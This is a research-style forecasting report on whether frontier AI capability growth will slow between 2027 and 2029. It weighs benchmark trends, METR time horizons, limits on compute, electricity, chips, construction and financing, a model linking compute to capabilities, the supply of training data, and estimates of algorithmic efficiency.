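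*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents new measurements that METR released on 20 November 2026, and its title states the main result. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an account by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models have plenty of room to improve on these tests, but one round of results can't show how fast they are improving.

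Public measurements also miss what developers have not released, so a slowdown could begin inside the companies months before it reached the public index. On 5 November, METR reported that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That estimate includes unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could argue that the pace had not changed apart from a jump at Mythos. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

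### Shorter horizons in real research work

Benchmark scores might keep improving while useful work lags behind. *The Real World vs the Graphs*, by the writer Ramez Naam, argues that this is already happening. From data that Google and OpenAI published about their own research, Naam calculates that AI completes 80% of tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. METR horizons estimated from ECI scores are 41 times the Google figure and 33 times the OpenAI figure. Naam adds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend.

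A large gap is unsurprising, because METR's tasks differ from ordinary work in ways that Witkin lists in *Against the METR graph* and METR acknowledges. A computer can score every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely limited, and few mistakes carry a penalty. Naam acknowledges that METR also expected people who know a project well to finish some tasks up to ten times faster than the programmers it timed. A constant gap would only delay progress, since models improving at the trend rate would make up a 33-fold difference in under two years. Naam's case for slower progress therefore depends on the gap widening.

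OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, in its November update, gives success rates for two lengths of task in March and October. METR assumes that success falls along an S-curve as the logarithm of task length rises. Applying that assumption to the middle of each range gives a rough estimate of the horizons:

| | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
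| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
| Implied horizon at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| Implied horizon at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% horizon grew at a pace equivalent to about 12 ECI points a year, close to the trend. The 80% horizon grew at a pace equivalent to about 3, which would be a stall. Naam is therefore probably right about the 80% success rate he chose, but progress at 50% was fast. The 80% estimates are also less certain, because they extrapolate from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes.

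Agents may fail some short tasks because the instructions are unclear or the tools break, and more capable models would not necessarily fix that. Researchers could also have changed the mix of tasks by giving agents harder work as they came to trust them. OpenAI found that success rates differed greatly between kinds of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models.

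METR has also compared what people and AI agents achieve for the same money when they try to speed up the training of a small language model. Each agent could spend up to $10,000. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025, made no real progress. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did better, but only made training about 1% and 1.5% faster, and no agent was better value than a person at budgets above $3,300.

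None of this directly changes the forecast for the reference question, because the ECI is built from benchmarks. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much since 2024 on tasks whose results are hard to check. If Naam is right, the index could stay on its trend while AI becomes useful, or dangerous, more slowly than the trend suggests. Anyone using the forecast to decide on an intervention would need to estimate that lag separately.

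### How long to wait before calling a slowdown

Suppose the ECI's growth rate halves on 1 January 2027, from 14 to 7 points a year. The index would then be 1.75 points lower after three months, and 7 points lower after a year, than it would have been without the slowdown. New test results alone have moved individual models' scores by about 1.75 points.

In June 2026, Epoch AI's 90% interval for the next record-setting model was 8 points wide. That corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.4 points for a single record, and about 3.5 for the difference between two. For illustration, take a forecaster who starts with a 20% probability that the trend has halved and an 80% probability that it hasn't changed. If the measured gain is exactly what a halved trend predicts, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by

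e^(D² / (2 × 3.5²))

where D is the shortfall in points. After a year that factor is 7.4, which turns odds of 1 to 4 into 1.85 to 1, or 65%.

| Time since the trend halved | Gain at 14 points a year | Gain at 7 points a year | Shortfall | Probability that the trend has halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.5 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 22% |
| 6 months | 7 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 29% |
| 12 months | 14 | 7 | 7 | 65% |
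| 18 months | 21 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 96% |

Several months of slow growth can be a false alarm, as they were in 2025. OpenAI's o3 set an ECI record of 147.1 on 16 April, and by 17 November the record had risen only to 150.3. That is a pace of 5.5 points a year, less than half the trend rate. Gemini 3 Pro came out the next day, and by 11 December GPT-5.2 Pro had raised the record to 155.1, which brought the pace since April to 12 points a year.

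A sensible rule is to wait 12 months before calling a slowdown likely and 18 months before treating it as established. A complete halt would produce the same shortfall from the trend in half the time. METR's time horizon is unlikely to detect a slowdown sooner, because a year at half the trend rate would leave it below the expected value by a factor of about 2.6, while the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 covered a factor of 13. Before announcing a slowdown, a forecaster should also check that the best models still fail a good share of the tests and that no developer is holding back a finished model.

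Under this rule, nobody could confirm a slowdown that began in January 2027 until the middle of 2028, when half the reference question's window would have passed. Developers order chips and build data centres well before they release the models trained on them, so changes in compute can give an earlier warning.

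## Forecasting compute and what a compute slowdown would do

Companies are now arranging the factories, power connections and loans needed for the chips that will train the best models of 2028. A compute forecast can therefore start from four limits: electricity, chips, construction time and money. Training data could also run short, but that limit is less rigid because developers can partly make up for a shortage with better methods.

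### Electricity and chips

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated how large a training run could be by 2030 if developers were willing to pay for it. Its central answer was 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute behind GPT-4. Reaching that size would continue the growth of about fourfold a year that Epoch AI measured at the time. The study gave a range for each physical limit:

| Limit | Supply by 2030 | Largest training run |
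|---|---|---|
| Electricity at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Electricity across several US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP |

The H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power. Epoch AI expected electricity to run short first and chips second.

The electricity estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s. Each chip draws up to 1,700 watts, including cooling and other equipment, for a total of 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, less precise arithmetic to halve the energy per operation, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power requirement by a factor of 24, to about 200 times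 Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

US data centres had a capacity of about 40 GW in 2024. Growth of 15% a year would bring that to 90 GW by 2030, and uses other than AI would take about 60 GW of it. Epoch AI guessed that the largest AI company might hold a third of the remaining 30 GW and put 80% of its share into a single training run. That gives about 8 GW, slightly more than the 6 GW the run needs.

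These limits could matter before 2030. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025. If the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year from there, they would pass 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in the spring of 2029 and reach 7 × 10²⁹ by the end of that year, which is more than any single site in the study could power. However, training compute grew little in the year to early 2026. If the largest run is still close to Grok 4's level at the end of 2026, growing fivefold a year would bring it to only 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP by the end of 2029. Electricity and chips alone therefore don't rule out fivefold annual growth through 2029, though they leave little room for it if runs have already caught up with the fivefold trend.

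The 2024 study named two bottlenecks in chip production: high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to the processor, and advanced packaging, the manufacturing step that joins the memory to the processor. Both still limited production in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, while the processors themselves did not. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that memory rose from 52% of the component costs of AI chips in early 2024 to 63% by May 2026, though part of that rise may come from designers putting more memory on each chip. Rental prices are a clearer sign of scarcity, and they rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

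### Taking a larger share of the world's chips

Training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, projected that training compute would keep growing four- to fivefold a year, making the largest runs of 2030 about 1,000 times bigger than those of 2025. It projected that the world's installed computing power would grow only 2.3-fold a year. Runs could grow faster than installed capacity by taking a larger share of it, since a frontier run used only about 2.5%. The report found no single compelling argument that progress would stop before 2030. It listed the most credible causes of a slowdown as a change in investor sentiment, strict regulation, and shortages of chips or energy.

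The supply has since grown slightly faster than that forecast. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimated that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. An earlier estimate by Epoch AI was 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so growth has probably slowed. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has also grown more slowly, at about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. If sales keep growing at that rate, the total stock will eventually grow at the same rate, because the newest chips always make up most of it. There are hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

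If training compute grows fivefold a year and the stock grows 2.6-fold, the share of the stock that a single run needs almost doubles every year. Starting from 2.5%, it would reach about 18% after three years. The 2024 study's guess for the most one company could put into a run works out at 26% of US AI capacity, so a run that large might just fit within the limit.

In practice, the room for growth may run out sooner, because developers also need chips for experiments and for paying customers. In its 2025 article on lead times, Epoch AI expected that moving chips to training would sustain fivefold growth for only one or two more years. Customer demand makes that shift harder. In May 2026, Epoch AI warned that a "compute crunch" was likely near because demand was growing much faster than the capacity to serve it. More efficient software and hardware have since relieved some of the pressure.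 Epoch AI found that the amount of work AI agents can do on the world's chips grew 4.6-fold in a year, far more than the chips' raw computing power did.

Developers can also gain compute by increasing their share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers used less than half. OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year. If two companies with a combined 20% share grew their compute fourfold a year while the world's total grew threefold, they would hold about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. If the total grew only 2.6-fold a year, they would reach 80% in a little over three years, or by early 2029 counting from the end of 2025.

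After that, the leading developers can't expand their compute faster than the chip industry grows. Epoch AI calculates that for their compute to keep growing fourfold a year, total spending on chips and data centres would have to more than double annually, even though chips get better each year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, even doubling each year would mean $4 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI considers this possible only if AI greatly accelerates economic growth. If it doesn't, Epoch AI still doesn't expect progress to stop, since even constant spending would add to the stock of chips for years.

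### Construction time

Epoch AI's argument about lead times doesn't depend on any resource running out. A lead time is the delay between planning an AI project and deploying the resulting model. It grows with the size of the project because larger projects require slower kinds of construction:

| What the developer needs | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
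| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Investors could in theory pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, but they don't know what it would earn. They are more likely to expand perhaps tenfold, wait for the new models to reach customers, and then decide on the next step. Each larger step takes longer to build, so investors also wait longer for the evidence they need to approve the next one.

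Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. On that trend, the company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. If every tenfold expansion adds a year to the lead time, it would take until about 2035. The value of the compute would then grow by an average of about 52% a year instead of 120%. Chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so computing power would still roughly double annually.

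The five-year delay is uncertain. The article mostly assumes that each tenfold expansion adds a year, but a later passage implies eight months and describes four as plausible. Builders can also work faster. xAI completed the first stage of its Colossus data centre in 122 days, and companies can apply for permits before they have the money.

Spending has so far grown faster than the article assumed. OpenAI spent about $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025 and planned to spend $50 billion in 2026. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. However, renting an existing data centre, as Anthropic did when it took over all of Colossus 1, lets a developer avoid long lead times only while other companies have chips to give up.

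The largest individual sites are a better test of construction speed. Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that the record for computing power at a single site had grown about 3.3-fold a year since August 2024. It expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2, which has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, until the second half of 2027. Two much larger sites, QTS Cedar Rapids and Meta's Hyperion, should then bring the record back to its trend by early 2028. When Epoch AI wrote about lead times, it expected Hyperion in late 2029 or 2030, so the project may be ahead of that earlier forecast, or the dates may refer to different stages of construction.

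Epoch AI considers delays to future sites more likely than early completion. If Cedar Rapids and Hyperion both opened a year late, the largest site would stay near 2 million H100-equivalents until late 2028. That is less than double the size of Colossus 2 more than two years earlier. A developer could still connect several sites for one training run, but this is uncommon and nobody has demonstrated it at the largest scale.

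### Money

Easing any of the other limits takes investment, which can change faster than any of them. The largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since the release of GPT-4 in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Worldwide AI capital spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output.

The cloud companies can no longer easily pay for this growth out of their earnings. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. The companies would then have to fund further growth by borrowing, drawing on savings or raising money from new shareholders.

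Lenders have so far been willing to finance AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines an expansion that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors committed to lend nearly $50 billion. About $34.5 billion of that pays for Google's AI chips, which a separate company will own and lease to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, covers most of the investors' losses on $30 billion of the chip debt. The other $4.5 billion has no such guarantee and pays 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the guaranteed debt.

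Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. That seems right for projects of this size. But the guarantees show that many investors lent partly because of Broadcom's and Google's creditworthiness. Those companies would have to take on far larger risks to support a trillion-dollar cluster.

Executives from three smaller cloud companies, Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, discussed the financing problem on a panel organised by The Information. Capital is the main bottleneck, according to its account. The executives are not neutral, because their companies benefit from easier financing. These companies may still have a harder time raising money than Anthropic if no large supplier guarantees their debts. The article cites a projection of 156 GW of data-centre demand by 2030, which would require almost $7 trillion.

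Revenue is the best reason to expect investment to continue. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Anthropic's rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026. Together the two companies still earn about a tenth of what the industry spends on chips and data centres, although much of that spending also serves other customers. A year or two of weak revenue growth could therefore lead investors to spend less, while growth at the recent pace would soon justify much larger projects.

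A loss of confidence would take time to affect the ECI. Developers will train many 2027 models on chips they already have or have ordered, and most of the data centres due in early 2028 are under construction. An investment crash in 2028 would mainly affect models released near the end of the reference window or after it.

### A model linking compute to the time horizon

The effect of slower compute growth on capabilities depends on how much algorithms also slow down. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive an answer from two equations. The first makes the time horizon Y depend on effective compute:

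Y = F(A × C)

Here C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency and F is a function whose shape the model leaves open at first. The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute researchers use for experiments. A larger λ means extra experiments produce more progress, and a larger β means new ideas become harder to find at a faster rate as algorithms improve.

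Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If experimental compute grows steadily, this rate settles once the numerator and denominator grow equally fast. Algorithmic efficiency then grows at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. While compute grows quickly, settling to this rate takes only months.

Growth here means growth in the logarithm, so that repeated doubling counts as a constant rate. The growth of the time horizon is then

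growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + λ/β × growth of E)

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. If training and experiments keep the same shares of a developer's research compute, both grow at the same rate, and

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Whitfill and colleagues observe that both compute and the time horizon grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. This is possible only if γ stayed constant, which makes F a power function, with Y proportional to (A × C)^γ. Halving compute growth would therefore halve the growth of the time horizon.

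They estimate γ at about 0.454 and cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With those values, doubling training compute without improving algorithms lengthens the time horizon by 37%. If experimental compute also doubles and algorithms improve accordingly, the total increase is about 85%. Better algorithms contribute almost as much as the extra training compute.

### How far the evidence supports the model

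To test the power function, Whitfill and colleagues compared models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in each family shared the same algorithms but used different amounts of compute. For Qwen they inferred time horizons from benchmark scores, while for Llama they also ran METR's tasks directly, though less carefully than METR usually does. If the theory is right, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, with the same slope in both families.

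A single slope explained most of the variation, with an R² of 0.906 (1 would be a perfect fit), which excludes constant differences between the families and between benchmarks. The line flattened somewhat among the largest models, perhaps because Meta trained all its Llama models on the same amount of text, which is not the most efficient use of compute for the larger ones. Correcting for this raised R² to 0.949.

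Whitfill and colleagues don't regard the result as decisive. The comparison also tests only the link between effective compute and the time horizon. Because algorithms are the same within each family, it can't show whether progress in algorithms depends on experimental compute. The model assumes that it does, which is why a compute slowdown has such a large effect in the model.

More recent measurements also weaken the premise of steady growth. METR estimates that the time horizon has grown more than twice as fast since 2024 as over the whole period since 2019. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, but its growth did not speed up to match. Either the gain from each unit of compute increased, or algorithms improved for reasons that the model leaves out. But using a developer's total research compute, rather than the compute in its largest training run, helps explain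 why capabilities kept rising in 2025 while the largest runs barely grew.

Whitfill and colleagues tried two changes to the model. In one, algorithms also depend on human researchers. If OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth then reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. In the other, the benefit of extra compute shrinks as models grow, which fits the two families slightly better. This change makes the delays longer, with week-long tasks arriving seven years later than the trend suggests instead of two.

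### The delay to month-long tasks

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that computing power per dollar would keep improving at its past rate and that compute growth after 2030 would stay at its 2029–2030 level. In their forecast, OpenAI's compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

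The compute slowdown would delay when AI can complete tasks that take a person a month. The date would slip from 2029 to 2033 for a 50% success rate, and by seven years for an 80% success rate. Harder milestones would be delayed longer because more of the progress toward them would have to happen after the slowdown begins.

The model excludes self-sustaining software progress, in which AI systems improve AI software ever faster without more chips, because it treats experimental compute as the only input to research. In the model, adding a million AI researchers without adding chips would produce no extra discoveries. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their forecast to the time before such a feedback loop begins. If AI can replace experiments with better reasoning, or design experiments that use less compute, the delays would be shorter.

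Even if the model is right, the forecast doesn't imply a slowdown as the reference question defines it. Suppose the trend in compute continues through 2027 and the ECI gains 14 points that year. Compute growth in 2028 and 2029 would then have to fall below a quarter of its old rate to keep the three-year gain under 21 points. Most of the four-year delay in reaching month-long tasks builds up in the 2030s.

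OpenAI has also made new plans since the forecast. It planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 spending. Epoch AI reports an internal forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2027, compared with 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. OpenAI projects $121 billion in compute spending by 2028, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

If that last figure is the total for 2028, spending would grow by about 56% a year after 2026. With chips 30% more cost-effective each year, OpenAI's computing power would roughly double annually, down sharply from fourfold growth. The plan for 2027 implies faster growth. Going from about 5.5 GW, the middle of outside forecasts for the end of 2026, to 12 GW would more than double electrical capacity alone, and newer chips would also do more work per watt. The company's plans, which it could revise again, therefore fit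 rapid growth in 2027 followed by a slowdown in 2028, much like the path that Whitfill and colleagues used, but from a higher level.

### Three branches for 2027 to 2029

A forecaster can simplify this into three branches, in which training compute grows by an average of about 5x, 2x or 1.4x a year. Rates in between can go to the closer branch, with the boundaries at about 3.2x and 1.7x.

If the compute used in the largest training run keeps growing about 5x a year, as it has since 2020, while the stock of chips grows 2.6x a year, the largest run would need about seven times its current share of the world's chips by the end of 2029. Developers would have to take many more chips from other companies, cut back on experiments or persuade investors to expand the supply faster.

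Even without an investment crash, growth would slow to near 2x a year if the share of the chip stock used for training runs stopped rising and capital spending grew by about 40% a year instead of the recent 70%. If the stock at the end of 2026 is set to 1 and has grown 2.6-fold in a year, about 0.62 of it is new. With 40% more money and chips that are 30% more cost-effective each year, annual additions grow 1.82-fold a year, to 1.12, 2.04 and 3.71. The stock then reaches 7.9 after three years, close to the 8 that doubling every year would give.

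The stock of computing power would grow about 1.4x a year if the industry added the same amount every year as it did in 2026, reaching 2.85 times its initial level after three years. Because chips keep improving, annual additions would stay that flat only if spending fell by about 23% a year, to less than half its 2026 level by 2029. This would take a serious loss of investor confidence or a lasting interruption in the chip supply, and it would have to begin early in the window.

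The next table converts the branches into ECI points under two assumptions about algorithms. In the third column, algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute, as in the model by Whitfill and colleagues. In the last column, algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year whatever happens to compute.

| Training compute per year | Compute after three years | ECI gain if algorithms slow with compute | ECI gain if algorithms keep their pace |
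|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | 125x | 42 points | 42 points |
| 2x | 8x | 18 points | 28 points |
| 1.4x | 2.7x | 9 points | 22 points |

If algorithmic progress slows along with compute, the 2x branch produces a slowdown and the 1.4x branch produces a stall. Continued growth in research staff would raise the gains to about 20 points in the 2x branch and 12 in the 1.4x branch, which would turn the stall into a slowdown. If algorithmic progress keeps its pace, both branches gain at least 21 points, though the 1.4x branch only barely does.

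The table assumes that growth changes at the start of 2027 and that training and experimental compute grow together. A developer that reaches 5x by moving chips from experiments to training would gain less than 42 points in the model. For example, if experimental compute grew only 2.6x a year, the gain would be about 34 points.

If compute grows unevenly, the ECI gain can also fall on the other side of the threshold from the branch that matches the average growth. For example, growth of 5x in 2027 and 2x in each of the next two years averages 2.7x a year, which falls in the 2x branch. But the ECI would gain about 26 points, which is above the threshold, even if algorithmic progress slowed with compute. Under that assumption, compute would have to grow by an average of about 2.2x a year, or 11-fold over three years, to avoid a slowdown. The forecaster should count only compute that arrives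 in time to train models released by the end of 2029, since a data centre that opens that autumn will contribute almost nothing to the final score.

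## Forecasting data and algorithmic progress

A developer with plenty of chips also needs training data and methods that use the chips well. The supply of human-written text is finite, so a forecaster can estimate when it will run short, but algorithms have no comparable limit. The main uncertainty is whether algorithms would keep improving if compute growth slowed, since that determines whether a moderate fall in compute growth would slow growth in the ECI.

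### The stock of human text

Developers count text in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model reads. A token is about 0.8 English words. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the public internet holds the equivalent of about 300 trillion tokens of usable human text, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

Villalobos and colleagues started from the size of Google's index, which they put at 250 billion pages. At 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token, that comes to about 440 trillion tokens. Their simulation, which allows for uncertainty in each number, gives a median of 510 trillion. After removing duplicates, a developer can probably use 10% to 40% of this text without making the model noticeably worse. Developers can also train a model on the same text several times, which Villalobos and colleagues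 counted as multiplying the stock by up to five. For example, a fifth of 510 trillion tokens, counted three times, is 306 trillion.

The date when this text runs out depends on how much each training run needs. For a given amount of compute, a model performs best if it reads about 20 tokens for each of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. This implies

D = √(20/6 × C)

where D is the number of tokens and C the training compute in FLOP. A run with a hundred times more compute therefore needs only ten times more text. Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP correspond to about 41 trillion tokens, roughly a seventh of the stock. A run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need about 400 trillion tokens, close to everything that Villalobos and colleagues expected to be available by then. They put the median date for such a run in 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032.

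Many developers train smaller models on more text than the formula gives, because smaller models cost less to run for customers. With five times as many tokens per parameter, the text would run out at about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The next table shows when the largest training run would reach each limit, starting from Grok 4.

| Growth of the largest run | Text runs out at 20 tokens per parameter | Text runs out at 100 tokens per parameter |
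|---|---|---|
| 5x a year since July 2025 | spring 2028 | early 2027 |
| No growth until the end of 2026, then 5x a year | late 2029 | mid-2028 |
| No growth until the end of 2026, then 2x a year | 2033 | mid-2030 |

The date in the first row is probably too early, because training compute grew little in the year to early 2026. The last row shows that slower compute growth postpones the shortage of text. A forecaster who already expects a compute slowdown should therefore make very little extra allowance for a data shortage.

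The first version of this estimate, *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), predicted that developers would use up high-quality text before 2026. It counted only about 10 trillion tokens as high-quality, about half of them from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages can work better than curated collections, which raised the estimated stock of usable text fivefold. The finding that models can be trained on the same text more than once without much harm raised it by another factor of two to five. Mostly because of these two findings, the median date for running out moved from 2024 to 2028. The 2024 version appears to be the latest full estimate.

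Copyright rulings could shrink the stock of training text. Under the reference question's rules, a ruling based on existing copyright law would count as part of the default. Epoch AI thought in 2024 that such rulings were unlikely to reduce the total volume much, but could deprive developers of some of the best text, such as books and news articles.

### Ways around a shortage of text

Training on the same text repeatedly is the simplest remedy, but each repetition helps less than the one before, and the estimate of 300 trillion tokens already includes the benefit. In experiments cited by Villalobos and colleagues, Muennighoff and colleagues found that repeating text and adding computer code can make up for losing as much as 75% of the original text.

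Developers can also keep enlarging their models without adding text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this could improve models as much as a hundredfold increase in compute would with enough text, after which the gains level off. If compute grows fivefold a year, a hundredfold increase takes almost three years. A developer that ran out of text in the spring of 2028 could therefore keep improving its models past the end of the reference window, although each improvement would require more compute.

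New human text is expensive or hard to obtain. Ten million people typing for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words in a year, and their wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Social media and private messages contain perhaps two quadrillion tokens, but using them would violate users' privacy, and competing companies own the platforms. Even if one developer could use all of this text, it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half.

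Images and video could provide about as much data as text. Epoch AI's 2024 study of the limits on training runs assumed around 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. At 22 tokens per image or second of video, these would add roughly 400 trillion tokens. After allowing for uncertainty about quality, repetition and the size of the internet, the study estimated a total of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens. Few studies have tested how much a model learns about language or reasoning from pictures, so image and video tokens may be less useful than the same number of text tokens.

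The most promising source is synthetic data, which is text written by AI models. By 2024 OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day, or more than 36 trillion a year. But models trained on the output of earlier models can lose information about how people write. Villalobos and colleagues cite work by Shumailov and colleagues in which repeated training of this kind made the output increasingly uniform and unrealistic. Other studies they cite found diminishing or negative returns from training on synthetic data. Making synthetic data more varied and mixing it with human text reduce the damage. Since developers can keep the human text they already have, they can avoid the worst case, in which each model learns only from the one before it.

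Synthetic data also takes compute to produce. Suppose a developer wants to train a model with ten times the compute of its best existing model. Epoch AI assumes that letting the existing model reason step by step takes ten times as much compute per answer, but makes the answers about as good as those of a model with ten times the training compute. Producing a full set of training data this way would then take about as much compute as training the new model, doubling the total. On the growth account, doubling compute adds about 3.6 ECI points, or three months of progress at the trend rate. The developer would lose those points once, and later growth could continue at its old pace. However, when Epoch AI made this calculation, nobody had shown that the method worked for pre-training at the frontier.

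Synthetic data works best when a computer can check it. A program can test generated code or find errors in a calculation, so a developer can generate many answers and train only on the correct ones. AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, and AlphaGeometry learned geometry entirely from synthetic problems. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers has the same advantage, and it needs new tasks more than new text. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including environments for this kind of training. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, suggests that data from AI systems' interactions, in simulations and in the real world, may overcome the data shortage fairly smoothly.

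It is less clear how well this works for tasks whose results can't be checked automatically, such as writing a persuasive essay or judging a business plan. A data shortage could therefore hold back AI's usefulness more than its ECI score, because benchmarks favour questions with clear answers.

In 2022, Epoch AI staff put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040 at about 20%. Spread evenly over 18 years, that is just under 4% for any three-year period. In 2023, Amodei put the chance that scaling would stagnate for lack of data at 10%. Several of the dates in the table above fall between 2027 and 2029, which is a reason to go higher than 4%. But the success of reasoning models since 2024 and the remaining gains from larger models are reasons to go lower. A chance of about 3% that data shortages alone will slow ECI growth in those three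 years seems reasonable.

### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

Researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they infer it from the training compute, capability and release date of many models, but companies often keep the compute secret. One method is to choose a level of capability, find the models that reached it with the least compute at each date, and measure how quickly that amount falls. This method needs few assumptions, but the results often depend on a handful of models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Those two models alone would imply that efficiency grows about fivefold a month, or about 240 million-fold (5¹²) a year.

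The alternative is to fit an equation relating capability, compute and date to all the models at once. This makes better use of the data, but the equation can be wrong. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, says one of his papers assumed that all developers had equally good algorithms and data at any one time. He reports Parker Whitfill's objection that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than the paper's estimate.

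The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which Ho and other colleagues published in 2024. The main estimates since then are higher:

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3x | Pre-training from 2012 to 2023 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3.5x | Mostly pre-training |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6x | Mostly pre-training, with some later stages |
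| MIRI, 2025 | 16x to 60x | Catch-up with existing capabilities from 2023 to 2025, including later stages |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different periods and stages of training, and the later stages that produced the reasoning models contributed little before 2023. They also depend on the method. With the data behind the sixfold estimate, a simpler statistical fit gives 20-fold a year, and a direct comparison of models gives tenfold.

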